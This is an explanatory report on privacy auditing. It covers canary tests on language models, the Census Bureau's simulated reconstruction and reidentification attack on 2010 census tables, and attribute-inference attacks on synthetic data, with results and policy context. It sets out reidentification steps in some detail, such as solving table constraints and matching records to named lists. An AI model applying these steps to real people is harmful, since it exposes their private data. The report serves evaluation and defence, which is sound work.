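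Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the final training run, so that the test measures the model the developer will release. Carlini and colleagues train a separate test model, which costs more but keeps the canaries out of the released model. In Mitchell and colleagues' main experiment, canaries replaced 6.4 per cent of the training data, which is more than most developers would want in a finished model.

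Some training data already contain usable canaries. Rossi (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, uses random strings such as cryptographic hashes and SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote computers. A tester can generate any number of similar strings for comparison without retraining the model. Other systems put confidential records in the model's prompt instead of training on them. For these systems, *ContextLeak* (2025) uses random strings, rare tokens and false statements as canaries, such as a claim that the sun rises in the west.

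### When canary results don't apply to real records

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI found that the same canary can give very different results depending on how the tester uses it. They trained a model to sort customers' messages to a bank and added canaries whose correct answer included a four-digit code. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the maximum exposure is 13.29 bits.

When the customer's message also contained the code during training, the model learned to copy it. When the testers hid the code in the message only during testing, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. When they also hid it during training, the model had to memorise the code, and median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. A tester who used only canaries with the code in both the message and the answer could wrongly conclude that the model was safe for records whose secrets appear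 only in the answer.

Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared in training. For canaries that appeared eight times, median exposure was 3.68 if they came early and 13.29 if they came late. This pattern reversed when the developers gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Median exposure was then 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones.

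A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the run. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the others did too, but reached the maximum when others appeared more often. A tester who mixes repetition counts in one run to save money may therefore overstate the leakage of rare records. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend varying the context, timing and mix of canaries before drawing conclusions about real data.

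### Leakage through the test's own results

The results of a test on real records can leak those records. Suppose a tester reports that an attack correctly guessed a yes/no field for 62 per cent of 400 known people. The tester then changes the guess for one person, and the reported accuracy rises to 62.25 per cent. Anyone who has seen both lists of guesses now knows that person's answer.

Opoku and Banahene prove a more general result that applies Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack to the test itself. The attacker knows who is in the protected sample but not their yes/no values, and can obtain exact averages calculated from those values. The accuracy of a list of guesses is equivalent to such an average, so each random list gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown values. With at least as many lists as people, the equations almost certainly have a single solution, which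 reveals everyone's value.

In simulations with 400 people, 40 such answers recovered 64 per cent of the values on average, 200 recovered 84 per cent, and 400 recovered all of them. A better method, which also used the values' known range, needed only about 240 answers to recover them all.

Rounding helps if it is coarse enough. For 400 people, rounding the accuracy to the nearest 0.75 percentage points raised the number of answers needed only to about 280. Rounding to the nearest 2.5 points prevented complete recovery in at least 19 of 20 trials, even with 480 answers. An attacker might still recover some of the values, though.

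Opoku and Banahene advise organisations to limit queries and to stop using a protected sample once the number of queries answered exactly reaches about half the number of records in the sample. An organisation that needs more answers can add differentially private noise to them. Canary results are safer to publish in detail because the secrets are invented.

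## Attacking published tables: the US Census

The US Census Bureau holds people's census answers, so it can attack its own published tables and check the guesses against those answers. It did this between 2016 and 2018 with tables from the 2010 census, and then adopted a new method to protect the 2020 census. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) give the full account, including later and more detailed tests, in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. All of them worked on it as Bureau employees or contractors.

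The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people in 6.2 million inhabited blocks, the smallest areas for which the Census Bureau publishes figures. Some blocks have one resident and others have more than a thousand. The Bureau protected the data mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. It made its tables from the swapped file and kept the share of swapped households secret.

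The Bureau also published a 10 per cent sample of individual records, but the sample didn't identify any area with fewer than 100,000 people. The main tables covered areas as small as single blocks, with no minimum population. The Bureau had assumed that totals reveal less than individual records do, and the attack tested that assumption.

### From tables to records

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of these sets to reconstruct five facts about each person: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (whether the person is Hispanic). The census has 63 categories of race, counting combinations, and the block tables together distinguish 38 age groups, which are single years up to 21, then ranges of two to five years, then 85 and over. A block can therefore contain 2 × 38 × 63 × 2 = 9,576 kinds of resident, and the attacker has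 to work out how many of each live there.

Every published count is a sum of some of these unknown numbers. Let *n*(*s*, *a*, *r*, *h*) be the number of residents with sex *s*, age group *a*, race *r* and ethnicity *h*. If a table lists two black women aged 55 to 59, then

$$\sum_{h} n(\text{female},\ \text{55 to 59},\ \text{black},\ h) = 2.$$

The unknowns must also be non-negative whole numbers. Abowd and colleagues gave these constraints, about five billion in all, to Gurobi, a commercial program that solves such problems. They kept the first solution it found for each area and wrote out one record per resident.

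One of their examples is a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. The published tables include these figures:

| Table | Figures for the block |
|---|---|
| Race | 12 black residents, 4 white |
| Ethnicity | No Hispanic residents |
| Sex by age, everyone | 1 man aged 67–69, 3 women aged 55–59, 2 women aged 70–74, and 10 others |
| Sex by age, white residents | 1 man aged 67–69, 1 woman aged 55–59, 2 women aged 70–74 |
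| Sex by age, black residents | 2 women aged 55–59, and 10 others |

Only one set of 16 records fits the tables. It contains a single man aged 67 to 69, who is white and not Hispanic. Anyone who knows that a man of that age lived in the block can look up his race and ethnicity.

Two of the tables give the number of males and females in every age group in every block, so a reconstruction can be wrong only about race, ethnicity and exact age. To estimate exact ages, Abowd and colleagues added tables for census tracts, larger areas for which the Bureau publishes counts by single year of age. The reconstructed records matched people's real answers on all five facts 91.9 per cent of the time when age was grouped, but only 46.6 per cent of the time when the exact age had to be right.

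### Where only one answer fits

A solver that stops at the first solution doesn't show whether there are others. Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. He considered the Bureau's claims highly suspect without proof that the solution is unique or that most solutions agree.

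Abowd and colleagues also tested whether only one set of records fits each block's tables. For each block, the solver looks for two sets of records that both reproduce all the tables but differ as much as possible. If the greatest possible difference is zero, only one set fits. The test uses only published figures, so a real attacker could run it too.

Only one reconstruction fits the tables in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks. These blocks tend to be small and contain 97 million people, just under a third of the population. Nationally, any reconstruction that fits the tables can differ from the Bureau's file on at most 20.1 per cent of records. Extra tables reduce the uncertainty quickly. An earlier version of the attack used 32 sets of tables and found a unique solution for 83 million people. Adding two more sets with details of race raised that by 14 million.

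The 97 million records are provably exact copies of records in the Bureau's swapped file, with age in groups. An attacker who relies on them can still be wrong about a person, because the swapped file does not always match people's real answers. It matches them for 96.4 per cent of records overall, but for only 74.0 per cent in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

### Linking the records to names

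The reconstructed records have no names. Abowd and colleagues attached them to named people as follows:

1. Take a list of people with their names, addresses, sexes and dates of birth, and convert each address to a census block.
2. For each reconstructed record, find someone on the list with the same block, sex and exact age. Remove both, so that neither can match again.
3. Repeat this for the remaining records, using age groups in place of exact ages.
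4. Copy the race and ethnicity from each matched record to the named person.
5. Compare the result with that person's own census answers.

An outside attacker could do every step except the last, which requires the confidential data or some other way to check a sample of the guesses. A match counts as correct only if the census recorded that person in that block with the same sex, age, race and ethnicity. The attack's precision is the percentage of matches that are correct.

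Abowd and colleagues tried two lists. The first contained 286.7 million commercial records that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. Only 37.1 per cent of these records agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. The second list came from the census and gave the identity, block, sex and age of 276 million people. It represents an attacker with excellent information about where people live, but none about their race or ethnicity.

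The attack matched 166.1 million people using the commercial list, 68.5 million of them correctly, a precision of 41.2 per cent. Using the census list, it matched 267.8 million, 208.5 million of them correctly, which raised the precision to 77.9 per cent.

### The missing baseline

The Bureau first described the attack in presentations and court filings, without comparing its results with what guessing would achieve. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) made that comparison in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. The Bureau had reported that 46.48 per cent of its reconstructed records matched a real person in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, and found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6 per cent of the time. Assigning everyone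 the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be correct 77.8 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 per cent, less than six percentage points below the Bureau's result.

They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was about three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. This pattern fits chance matches, which are more common in large blocks, better than it fits reconstruction, which ought to be easier in small ones. Paul Francis made a similar objection about guesswork in 2022.

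The Bureau's own results partly support these critics. Abowd and colleagues later compared the attack with two ways of guessing race and ethnicity. One always picks the most common combination in the block, and the other picks at random in proportion to how common each combination is.

| Source of race and ethnicity | Precision, commercial list | Precision, census list |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% |
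| Reconstruction attack | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Commonest combination in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| The confidential answers themselves | 49.4% | 86.1% |

With the commercial list, the attack did worse than guessing the most common combination. Even using the confidential answers beat that guess by only 3.5 points, mainly because the commercial list has so many people in the wrong place. National precision is therefore a poor measure of leakage, since it would barely change if the Bureau published everyone's real answers.

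The simulation by Ruggles and Van Riper has weaknesses too. It lets many random records match the same resident, which Abowd and colleagues say inflates the match rate; their own method uses each person only once. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the simulation matched age and sex only 2.6 per cent of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction matched all four characteristics just over 20 per cent of the time.

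Ruggles and Van Riper attribute most of the Bureau's errors in small blocks to guessing exact ages within five-year groups. They say anyone can rearrange one of the published tables into individual records "with near-perfect accuracy" if ages stay in groups. Both sides therefore agree that the tables contain something close to individual records but disagree about whether this puts anyone at risk.

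### People outside their block's majority

Abowd and colleagues reply that the overall averages hide the people most at risk. Their example is a block of ten non-Hispanic residents, nine white and one Asian. Suppose an attacker has to guess each resident's race from the other nine.

If the target is white, the attacker sees eight white residents and one Asian. Guessing the commonest race is then always right, and guessing in proportion is right eight times in nine. If the target is the Asian resident, the attacker sees nine white residents, and both rules wrongly guess white. Averaged over the ten residents, the accuracy of the two rules is

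$$\text{commonest: } \frac{9 \times 1 + 0}{10} = 90\%, \qquad \text{in proportion: } \frac{9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} + 0}{10} = 80\%.$$

Abowd and colleagues give about 81.1 per cent for guessing in proportion, which seems to be a mistake. Both rules do well overall but always fail on the Asian resident. If the published tables reveal that person's race, an attacker's accuracy rises only from 90 to 100 per cent, but all of that increase is leakage about one person.

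This comparison follows the same logic as reconstruction advantage. Doing it properly for the whole country would mean removing each person in turn and repeating the swapping, the tables and the attack each time. Abowd and colleagues took a shortcut by letting the guessing rules use the block's actual mix of residents, including the target, which slightly favours guesswork. They also looked separately at people whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination in their block.

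The clearest evidence comes from 3.4 million of these people. Each lives in a block with only one possible reconstruction and is the only resident of their sex and age group. With the census list, the results for this group were:

| Method | People matched | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95.2% |
| Random guess in proportion | 2,418,000 | 488,000 | 20.2% |
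| Commonest combination in the block | 2,418,000 | 61,000 | 2.5% |

The attacker could not have reached 95 per cent precision here by guessing. If these people had not taken part in the census, the tables would have contained no record in their block with their sex and age group for the attacker to match.

The attack was right about 2.3 million of the 3.4 million people, or 68 per cent, although the result is often shortened to 95 per cent accuracy for the whole group. It found no matching record for nearly a million others, probably because swapping had moved most of their records elsewhere. Swapping therefore seems to have protected more than a quarter of the group, but few of the rest. With the commercial list, precision was similar, at 95.4 per cent, but the attack was right about only 560,000 people.

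The leakage extends beyond this group. In blocks with fewer than 100 residents, 23.8 million people do not have the most common combination. The attack's precision for them was above 50 per cent, at least 32.6 percentage points higher than that of proportional guessing.

Ruggles and Van Riper had also argued that an intruder couldn't tell which inferences were true. The uniqueness test largely answers this objection, although it doesn't show which households the Bureau swapped. Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would go to the trouble of an attack, because they consider basic census facts not very sensitive and often easy to find elsewhere. No outsider is known to have identified anyone from the swapped tables.

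Abowd and colleagues answer that they used race and ethnicity only as an example. Other tables could help an attacker infer that a couple is in a same-sex marriage, that a child is adopted or that a household has more people than its lease allows. They didn't carry out these attacks, so the size of these risks is unknown.

They also say that stronger attacks were possible. Their attack used about 5 billion of the 150 billion published statistics, and each added table can only reduce the number of possible solutions. It also ignored people's names, which are often a clue to ethnicity, and better commercial lists may have existed in 2010. The attack's gain over guesswork is therefore a lower bound on what the tables leaked.

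### Swapping, suppression and noise on the same data

The attack showed a problem with the 2010 tables but not which alternative would be better, so Abowd and colleagues applied other protections to the 2010 answers and ran the same attack on the results. They tried swapping 5 per cent and 50 per cent of all homes, as well as the differentially private system that the Bureau used for 2020, at its final settings.

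The 2020 system, called the TopDown Algorithm, adds random noise to counts at every geographic level, from the nation down to the block. It then adjusts the noisy counts so that none are negative and the blocks add up to the totals for larger areas. Each state's total population stays exact.

Abowd and colleagues also calculated what the leakage would have been under a version of the 1980 census rules, which relied on suppression, or withholding figures. The results below are for the same 3.4 million people and the census list.

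| Protection | Correct inferences | Precision | Accuracy of the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 2,301,000 | 95.2% | The published 2010 tables |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3,111,000 | 97.4% | Similar to the published 2010 tables |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 1,568,000 | 77.9% | Far worse than the 2020 system on most statistics |
| 2020 differentially private system | 147,000 | 21.8% | Met the Bureau's requirements for the main uses |
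| Suppression under the 1980 rules | No provable limit | No provable limit | Up to 87.7% of block-level redistricting tables missing |

Swapping 5 per cent of homes leaked more than the original 2010 method, because the test version didn't concentrate on small blocks. Even after the Bureau's researchers had swapped half of all homes, the attacker was right more than three-quarters of the time. A household that isn't swapped keeps its exact record, so swapping does little to protect the people in it.

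An earlier version of the swapping test again shows how averages can mislead. Extreme swapping reduced the overall match rate only from 44.6 to 42.7 per cent, which Ruggles and Van Riper reasonably took as a sign that most of the matches occurred by chance. But among the 3.4 million exposed people, swapping 50 per cent of homes instead of 5 per cent halved the number of correct inferences.

Suppression failed mainly because it would have blanked out up to 83.8 per cent of the cells in the four tables used for redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries after each census. Mapmakers need figures for every block, because they build districts of nearly equal population out of blocks and nobody knows the new boundaries in advance. The 1980 rules also didn't withhold the extra cells needed to stop readers from working out a missing figure by subtraction, as they could in the seven-person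 block where the 84-year-old's row was missing.

Against the 2020 system, the attack was barely more precise than guessing in proportion, and it matched far fewer people. Accuracy suffered most in the smallest blocks. With ages grouped, 8.0 per cent of the reconstructed records agreed with people's real answers in blocks with fewer than ten residents, compared with 76.0 per cent in blocks with at least 1,000. Errors tend to cancel out when users add blocks together. But the system handles people and housing separately, so its tables show some blocks with residents but only vacant homes.

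Abowd and colleagues conclude that the 2020 system defends against this attack at the settings the Bureau chose, but they accept that undiscovered attacks might still succeed. They tested the system with the same attack used on the 2010 tables, not with one designed to exploit how the new system adds and adjusts its noise.

### What decided the method and what decided ε

The simulated attack persuaded the Bureau to abandon swapping, but it didn't determine how much noise the Bureau added. According to Abowd and colleagues, the Bureau relied only on the reconstruction results when it chose differential privacy in 2018. The more detailed evidence about identifying people came later.

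A panel of independent experts traced what happened next in the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023). From October 2019, the Bureau ran the 2010 data through successive versions of the new system and published the results, so that users could compare them with the original tables. When users found large errors, the Bureau raised ε, which reduced the noise:

| Tables | Trial version | Final version |
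|---|---|---|
| Redistricting, people | 4 (October 2019) | 17 (August 2021) |
| Redistricting, housing | 2 (October 2019) | 2.5 (August 2021) |
| Redistricting and later demographic tables combined | 40 (March 2022) | 53 (May 2023) |

The redistricting tables also had to meet an accuracy target. In any area with more than 500 people, the largest demographic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of the collected figure 95 per cent of the time. The Bureau set this target because the Voting Rights Act can require districts in which a minority group forms the majority.

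At ε = 17, one person's record can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 24 million, so the guarantee alone rules out very little. The National Academies panel doubted that such high values provide much protection. The main evidence that they do is that the attack failed. Bureau officials had the attack's results when they approved the settings for the later demographic tables in October 2022, but the redistricting tables had already been public for more than a year.

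The panel took no position on differential privacy in general, but it criticised how the Bureau introduced it. The Bureau chose the system late, had not tried it in a census and had no backup plan. The main demographic tables appeared more than three years after census day, compared with less than 17 months for the 2010 census, and the number of block-level tables fell from 73 to 36. The panel also couldn't fully assess the simulated attack, because the Bureau had not yet released a complete description of it.

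### The 2026 ban on noise

The Bureau can't use the same system for the 2030 census under current policy. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans the Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product it publishes. The Bureau must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding figures or combining small areas, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so it rules out the 2010 method as well as the 2020 one.

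The department says its priority is accuracy, and its spokesperson told NPR that coarsening would maintain public confidence in the data (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist and the lead author of the attack study, told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the redistricting tables. He expected most mapmakers to find such tables unusable.

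Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to the order in a published statement that many other computer scientists signed. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen point out that the order moves the Bureau back towards its 1980 standards, which the Bureau had called insufficient after its simulated attacks.

The 2010 tables already grouped most adult ages into ranges, and the attack still exposed millions of people. The Bureau would therefore have to coarsen the data further, perhaps by using larger areas or fewer categories of race. It could test each option with the same solver and the same check for uniqueness, because both work on exact totals, and a rounded figure would become a range in the constraints.

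*Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) reports that the order has already disrupted planning for the 2030 census, and that the Census Bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its largest household survey. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders said in August they were not discontinuing any data products. The Bureau plans to publish trial tables for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for public comments before it settles on a method.

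## Attacking synthetic and de-identified records

An attacker who has only the census tables must work back from totals to individual records, but one who has synthetic or de-identified data already has a table of records. De-identified records are real records with the names removed and some other details removed or altered. The attacker uses the released records to fill in what they don't know about a particular person.

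### Predicting the hidden fields

The basic attack treats the release as training data:

1. Separate the fields the attacker knows about the target, such as age, sex and education, from the hidden ones.
2. Choose a hidden field, such as occupation, and train a classifier on the released table to predict it from the known fields.
3. Apply the classifier to the real person's known fields.
4. Repeat for every other hidden field.

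The attacker needs no access to the generator that produced the release. The attack is a form of imputation, so better methods for filling gaps in survey data also improve the attack.

Predicting each field separately ignores the links between hidden fields. In their *SoK* on synthetic tabular data, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock introduce a stronger attack, CoBP-RA, that uses these links. It works as follows:

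1. A random forest gives a probability for every possible value of each hidden field.
2. The attack joins the fields into a tree, preferring links between fields that reveal most about each other.
3. For each link, it takes the 100 released records most similar to the target and calculates how much more often each pair of values occurs together than it would by chance.
4. Linked fields then adjust each other's probabilities, a method called belief propagation.

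Suppose the random forest gives a man a 60 per cent chance of working in sales and 40 per cent of farming, and is 90 per cent sure that he is self-employed. The 100 most similar records are:

| | Farming | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 32 | 8 |
| Employee | 8 | 52 |

If occupation and employment were unrelated, about 16 of these people would be self-employed farmers, so the pair occurs twice as often as chance predicts. The ratio is 1/3 for self-employed salespeople, 1/3 for employed farmers and 1.44 for employed salespeople. Weighting these by the man's employment probabilities gives

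$$\text{farming: } 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1.83, \qquad \text{sales: } 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1.44 = 0.44.$$

Multiplying by the original probabilities, 40 per cent for farming and 60 per cent for sales, and rescaling raises the probability of farming to 73 per cent. CoBP-RA weakens adjustments that come from uncertain fields, which reduces this to 59 per cent, but the prediction still changes from sales to farming.

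The attack uses similar records instead of the whole table because the random forest already accounts for the known fields. Using frequencies from the whole table would count that information twice.

### Fourteen attacks on thirteen generators

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock ran fourteen attacks against thirteen ways of producing a release, using five datasets: Adult, the 1940 census in Arizona, Californian housing, US businesses and diabetes. In the main comparison, the release came from 10,000 Adult records, and the attacker knew six fields and had to predict the other nine. The scores below use the rarity-weighted scale from 0 to 100, on which always guessing the most common value scores about 10.

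| Release | How it protects the data | Random forest | CoBP-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | Removes records with rare combinations of values and publishes the rest unchanged | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| TabDDPM | Generates records with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into data | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Synthpop | Generates one field at a time, based on those already generated | 28.8 | 30.7 |
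| Rank swapping | Swaps numerical values between real records | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| MST, ε = 10 | Generates records from noisy counts of pairs of values | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| CTGAN | Generates records with a neural network trained to fool another | 21.2 | 24.9 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | As above, with much more noise | 16.0 | 16.1 |

CoBP-RA had the highest average score across the releases compared, 28.2, but a plain random forest averaged 26.5. The random forest's score ranged from 16.0 to 52.3 depending on the release.

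The same researchers also came first in a NIST exercise. NIST's *Understanding Data Deidentification* invited the public to reconstruct people's hidden values from its benchmark releases between March and June 2025. The data in NIST's *privacy_collaborative_research_cycle* include the original records and a withheld set for comparison, so anyone can now repeat such tests and calculate a baseline.

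### Why the release mattered more than the attack

An attack can use only the patterns that survive in the release. Cell suppression leaves thousands of real records intact, so attacking it mostly means looking people up. MST keeps only some of the relationships between pairs of fields, and a better classifier can't recover the others.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock tested whether combining attacks would help. Choosing the right attack for each record would gain 11.4 points over the best single attack, but they found nothing in the known fields to indicate which attack to trust. Even weights tuned on the true answers gave no improvement. They also tried predicting the hidden fields in sequence, using each prediction to help with the next. Giving a random forest the true values of the earlier fields added only 4 points on TabDDPM's records.

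This result applies to good attacks. Against cell suppression, an attack that copies the most similar released record scored 55.7, while logistic regression, a simpler classifier, scored 17.3. Logistic regression scored 15.6 against MST at ε = 10, so a tester who used only logistic regression would have thought the two releases almost equally safe. Similarly, in NIST's exercise, one losing team scored between 242 and 248 on all nine releases, while the winning entry's scores ranged from 338 to 1,078.

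Even the best of the fourteen attacks did not exploit an obvious weakness in rank swapping, which left the rows in their original order and most columns unchanged. Copying the hidden values from the released table row by row scored 49.3, nearly twice as much as CoBP-RA. Shuffling the rows would stop this, but an attacker might still find the target's row by matching the unchanged fields.

The ranking of releases also depends on the number of records. On 1,000 diabetes records, the random forest scored 75.1 against TabDDPM and 58.6 against cell suppression. On 100,000 records, the order reversed, with the random forest scoring 47.7 against TabDDPM and 87.1 against cell suppression. More training data made TabDDPM less likely to memorise individuals, but fewer people had rare combinations of values, so cell suppression published more of the real records. A developer should therefore run the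 test on a dataset the size of the planned release.

All fourteen attacks used only the release and the target's known fields. An attacker who also had the generator's parameters, or knew which relationships it had measured, might do much better. The benchmark doesn't show how much the choice of attack would matter for such an attacker.

### How much noise helps

MST satisfies differential privacy. The random forest's score against it rose from 16.0 at ε = 0.1 to 22.1 at ε = 1, 24.1 at ε = 10 and 25.4 at ε = 1,000. Most of the protection was gone by ε = 10, and removing almost all the remaining noise made little difference.

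The other five differentially private generators showed a similar pattern on the Adult data. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score of three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator and the known fields. For the five of the six generators also tested at ε = 1,000, raising ε from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by −0.9 to +3.4 points. For three of them, the change was indistinguishable from zero.

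The scores level off because of limits on what the generators can represent. The Adult data have 15 fields and therefore 105 possible pairs, but MST measures only 14 pairs, just enough to connect all the fields. A larger ε makes those 14 sets of counts more accurate but doesn't add more pairs, so once the counts are accurate enough, the attacker has little more to gain.

The results for individual fields make the curve less informative than it looks. These are the average scores of five attacks against MST:

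| Hidden field | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education as a number | 22.0 | 56.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| Relationship within the household | 39.5 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 54.9 |
| Occupation | 8.4 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Income, high or low | 59.5 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59.3 |

The first field is a numerical code for the person's level of education, which the attacker already knows. It accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in the average score between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. The score for income, which people are more likely to want to keep private, hardly changes with the noise level. A developer who chose ε from the average alone would mostly be adding noise to hide something the attacker already knew.

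Much of what remains may not be leakage either. In a separate test with income as the only hidden field, attacks did no better on people in the data than on outsiders, within sampling error, for any of the six generators at the values of ε tried. But the test used only five samples, so it could have missed a moderate leak. For MST at ε = 1,000, the gap was 1.0 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.5 to 6.5. The gaps for rank swapping, TabDDPM and cell suppression were larger, ranging from 13.1 to 20.0 points.

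### Why membership inference keeps improving

Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, found that membership inference against MST and two similar generators kept improving as ε rose to 1,000. Their attack, MAMA-MIA, assumes that the attacker has data on the whole population and knows which generator the organisation used. The attacker first runs the generator 50 times on samples of the population to find out which combinations of fields it tends to measure. Each target *t* then gets the score

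$$\zeta(t) = \sum_F w_F \, \frac{P_{\text{release}}(F(t))}{P_{\text{population}}(F(t))}.$$

Here *F* is a combination of fields, *F*(*t*) is the target's values for those fields, and *w*<sub>*F*</sub> is the number of trial runs in which the generator measured that combination. The fraction compares how common those values are in the release and in the population. A high score suggests that the target was in the data.

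With less noise, the release follows the original sample more closely, including its chance differences from the population. These small differences help identify who was in the sample, but they hardly help predict anyone's occupation. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock add that membership is a yes-or-no question, while reconstruction means choosing among many combinations of values.

The results also depend on the type of attack. In the *SoK*, simple membership tests based on the distance between a person's record and the nearest synthetic one did no better than chance against MST at either noise level tested. MAMA-MIA succeeded because it was designed for the generator. *TAMIS* (2025) describes an attack that matches or outperforms MAMA-MIA against MST and PrivBayes, another differentially private generator, and needs less computation and less knowledge. Nobody has shown that a reconstruction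 attack designed for a specific generator would level off at ε = 10.

The levelling-off is therefore an observed result that isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. As with the Israeli birth records, differential privacy at ε = 10 guarantees little protection. In randomised response, for example, the publisher reverses some yes/no answers at random, and at ε = 10 nearly all the published answers are still true. The six generators leak less than this because they reduce the data to counts of small combinations of fields. The benchmark didn't include neural networks trained with DP-SGD or language models that generate tables, and these may not level off in the same way.

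### Who is most exposed

To find out who was most at risk, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock compared the 10% of people whose known fields were most unusual with everyone else. They also broke down the random forest's scores by race. The scores below are for individual records and use a different scale from the earlier ones, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Release | Unusual people's score relative to others | American Indian or Alaska Native | Asian or Pacific Islander | Black | White |
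|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 2.3 times | 4.1 | 52.7 | 61.0 | 29.8 |
| TabDDPM | 3.4 times | 8.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Synthpop | 1.0 times | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 1.0 times | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

TabDDPM exposed American Indian and Alaska Native people seven times as much as white people. Few synthetic records share an unusual combination of values, so those that do may closely follow one real person. Cell suppression protected this group better because it removed many of their records. Under suppression, however, Black and Asian people scored much higher than white people, and unusual people scored more than twice as high as the rest. These figures don't fit the *SoK*'s conclusion that suppression mainly endangers the majority. Removing the rarest records seems to have left members of somewhat larger minorities highly exposed.

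MST spread the risk more evenly, but some of the groups were small. American Indian and Alaska Native people made up 1.1 per cent of the data, or about 110 of the 10,000 records.

Reconstruction and membership attacks can also identify different people as at risk. For TabDDPM, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock ranked the 10,000 people in the training data by how well a random forest reconstructed their records, and again by how close the nearest synthetic record was. The two methods put 3,269 people on opposite sides of the median risk. Unrelated rankings would do so for roughly 5,000, so the methods overlap but neither can replace the other. People flagged only by the distance method tended to be typical, with records that TabDDPM had nearly copied, while those flagged only by reconstruction tended to be unusual and have no close copy in the release.

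### TAPAS and Anonymeter

Two free Python toolkits automate much of this testing. One is *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a library that tests a generator against a range of attackers. The tester specifies what the attacker knows and wants to learn, and TAPAS runs the attacks and measures their success. Its attacks include searching for the closest synthetic record, training shadow models and predicting hidden fields with a classifier.

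Anonymeter measures three risks that European data protection regulators use to judge whether data are anonymous: singling out one person, linking two records that belong to the same person, and inferring a hidden field. For each risk, it compares an attack on people in the original data with the same attack on people outside it and with random guessing. France's data protection regulator found no reason to doubt that these methods can assess the three risks effectively, but left organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable.

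Neither toolkit appears to have had a recent update. DepScope's *anonymeter* page lists version 1.0.0 as the latest and dates the last update to 2 February 2024. An index entry for the Alan Turing Institute's *TAPAS* repository shows 45 open issues, no formal releases and no new code for almost three years, although its documentation still describes the project as under active development.

Relying on an older toolkit can make a release look safer than it is. Golob and colleagues compared MAMA-MIA with the leading TAPAS attack on synthetic records from Private-GSD, a differentially private generator, at ε = 10. They measured how often each attack ranked a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. The TAPAS attack scored 0.498, even after training on 4,000 simulated releases, while MAMA-MIA scored 0.612 with only 50 trial runs. Against MST, the two scored nearly the same,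 at 0.599 and 0.614, but the TAPAS attack took 1.78 days of processor time and MAMA-MIA took 14 minutes.

Developers can supplement the toolkits with the code that Golob, Pentyala and De Cock published for their attacks, including CoBP-RA. Those who work in the statistical programming language R can use a package, described by Templ and Thees in *riskutility*, that calculates more than 30 measures of disclosure risk.

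## Attacking trained models

A trained model contains no table of records, so an attacker has to reconstruct them from the model's weights (also called parameters), the gradients that produced those weights, or the model's outputs. For the simplest models, this takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### Exact recovery from a regression

Linear, ridge and logistic regression usually have a single best solution, where the effects of all the training records on the weights cancel out. An informed adversary can therefore calculate the missing record by solving for the one that makes them cancel. Balle and colleagues prove that this works for a broad family of such models.

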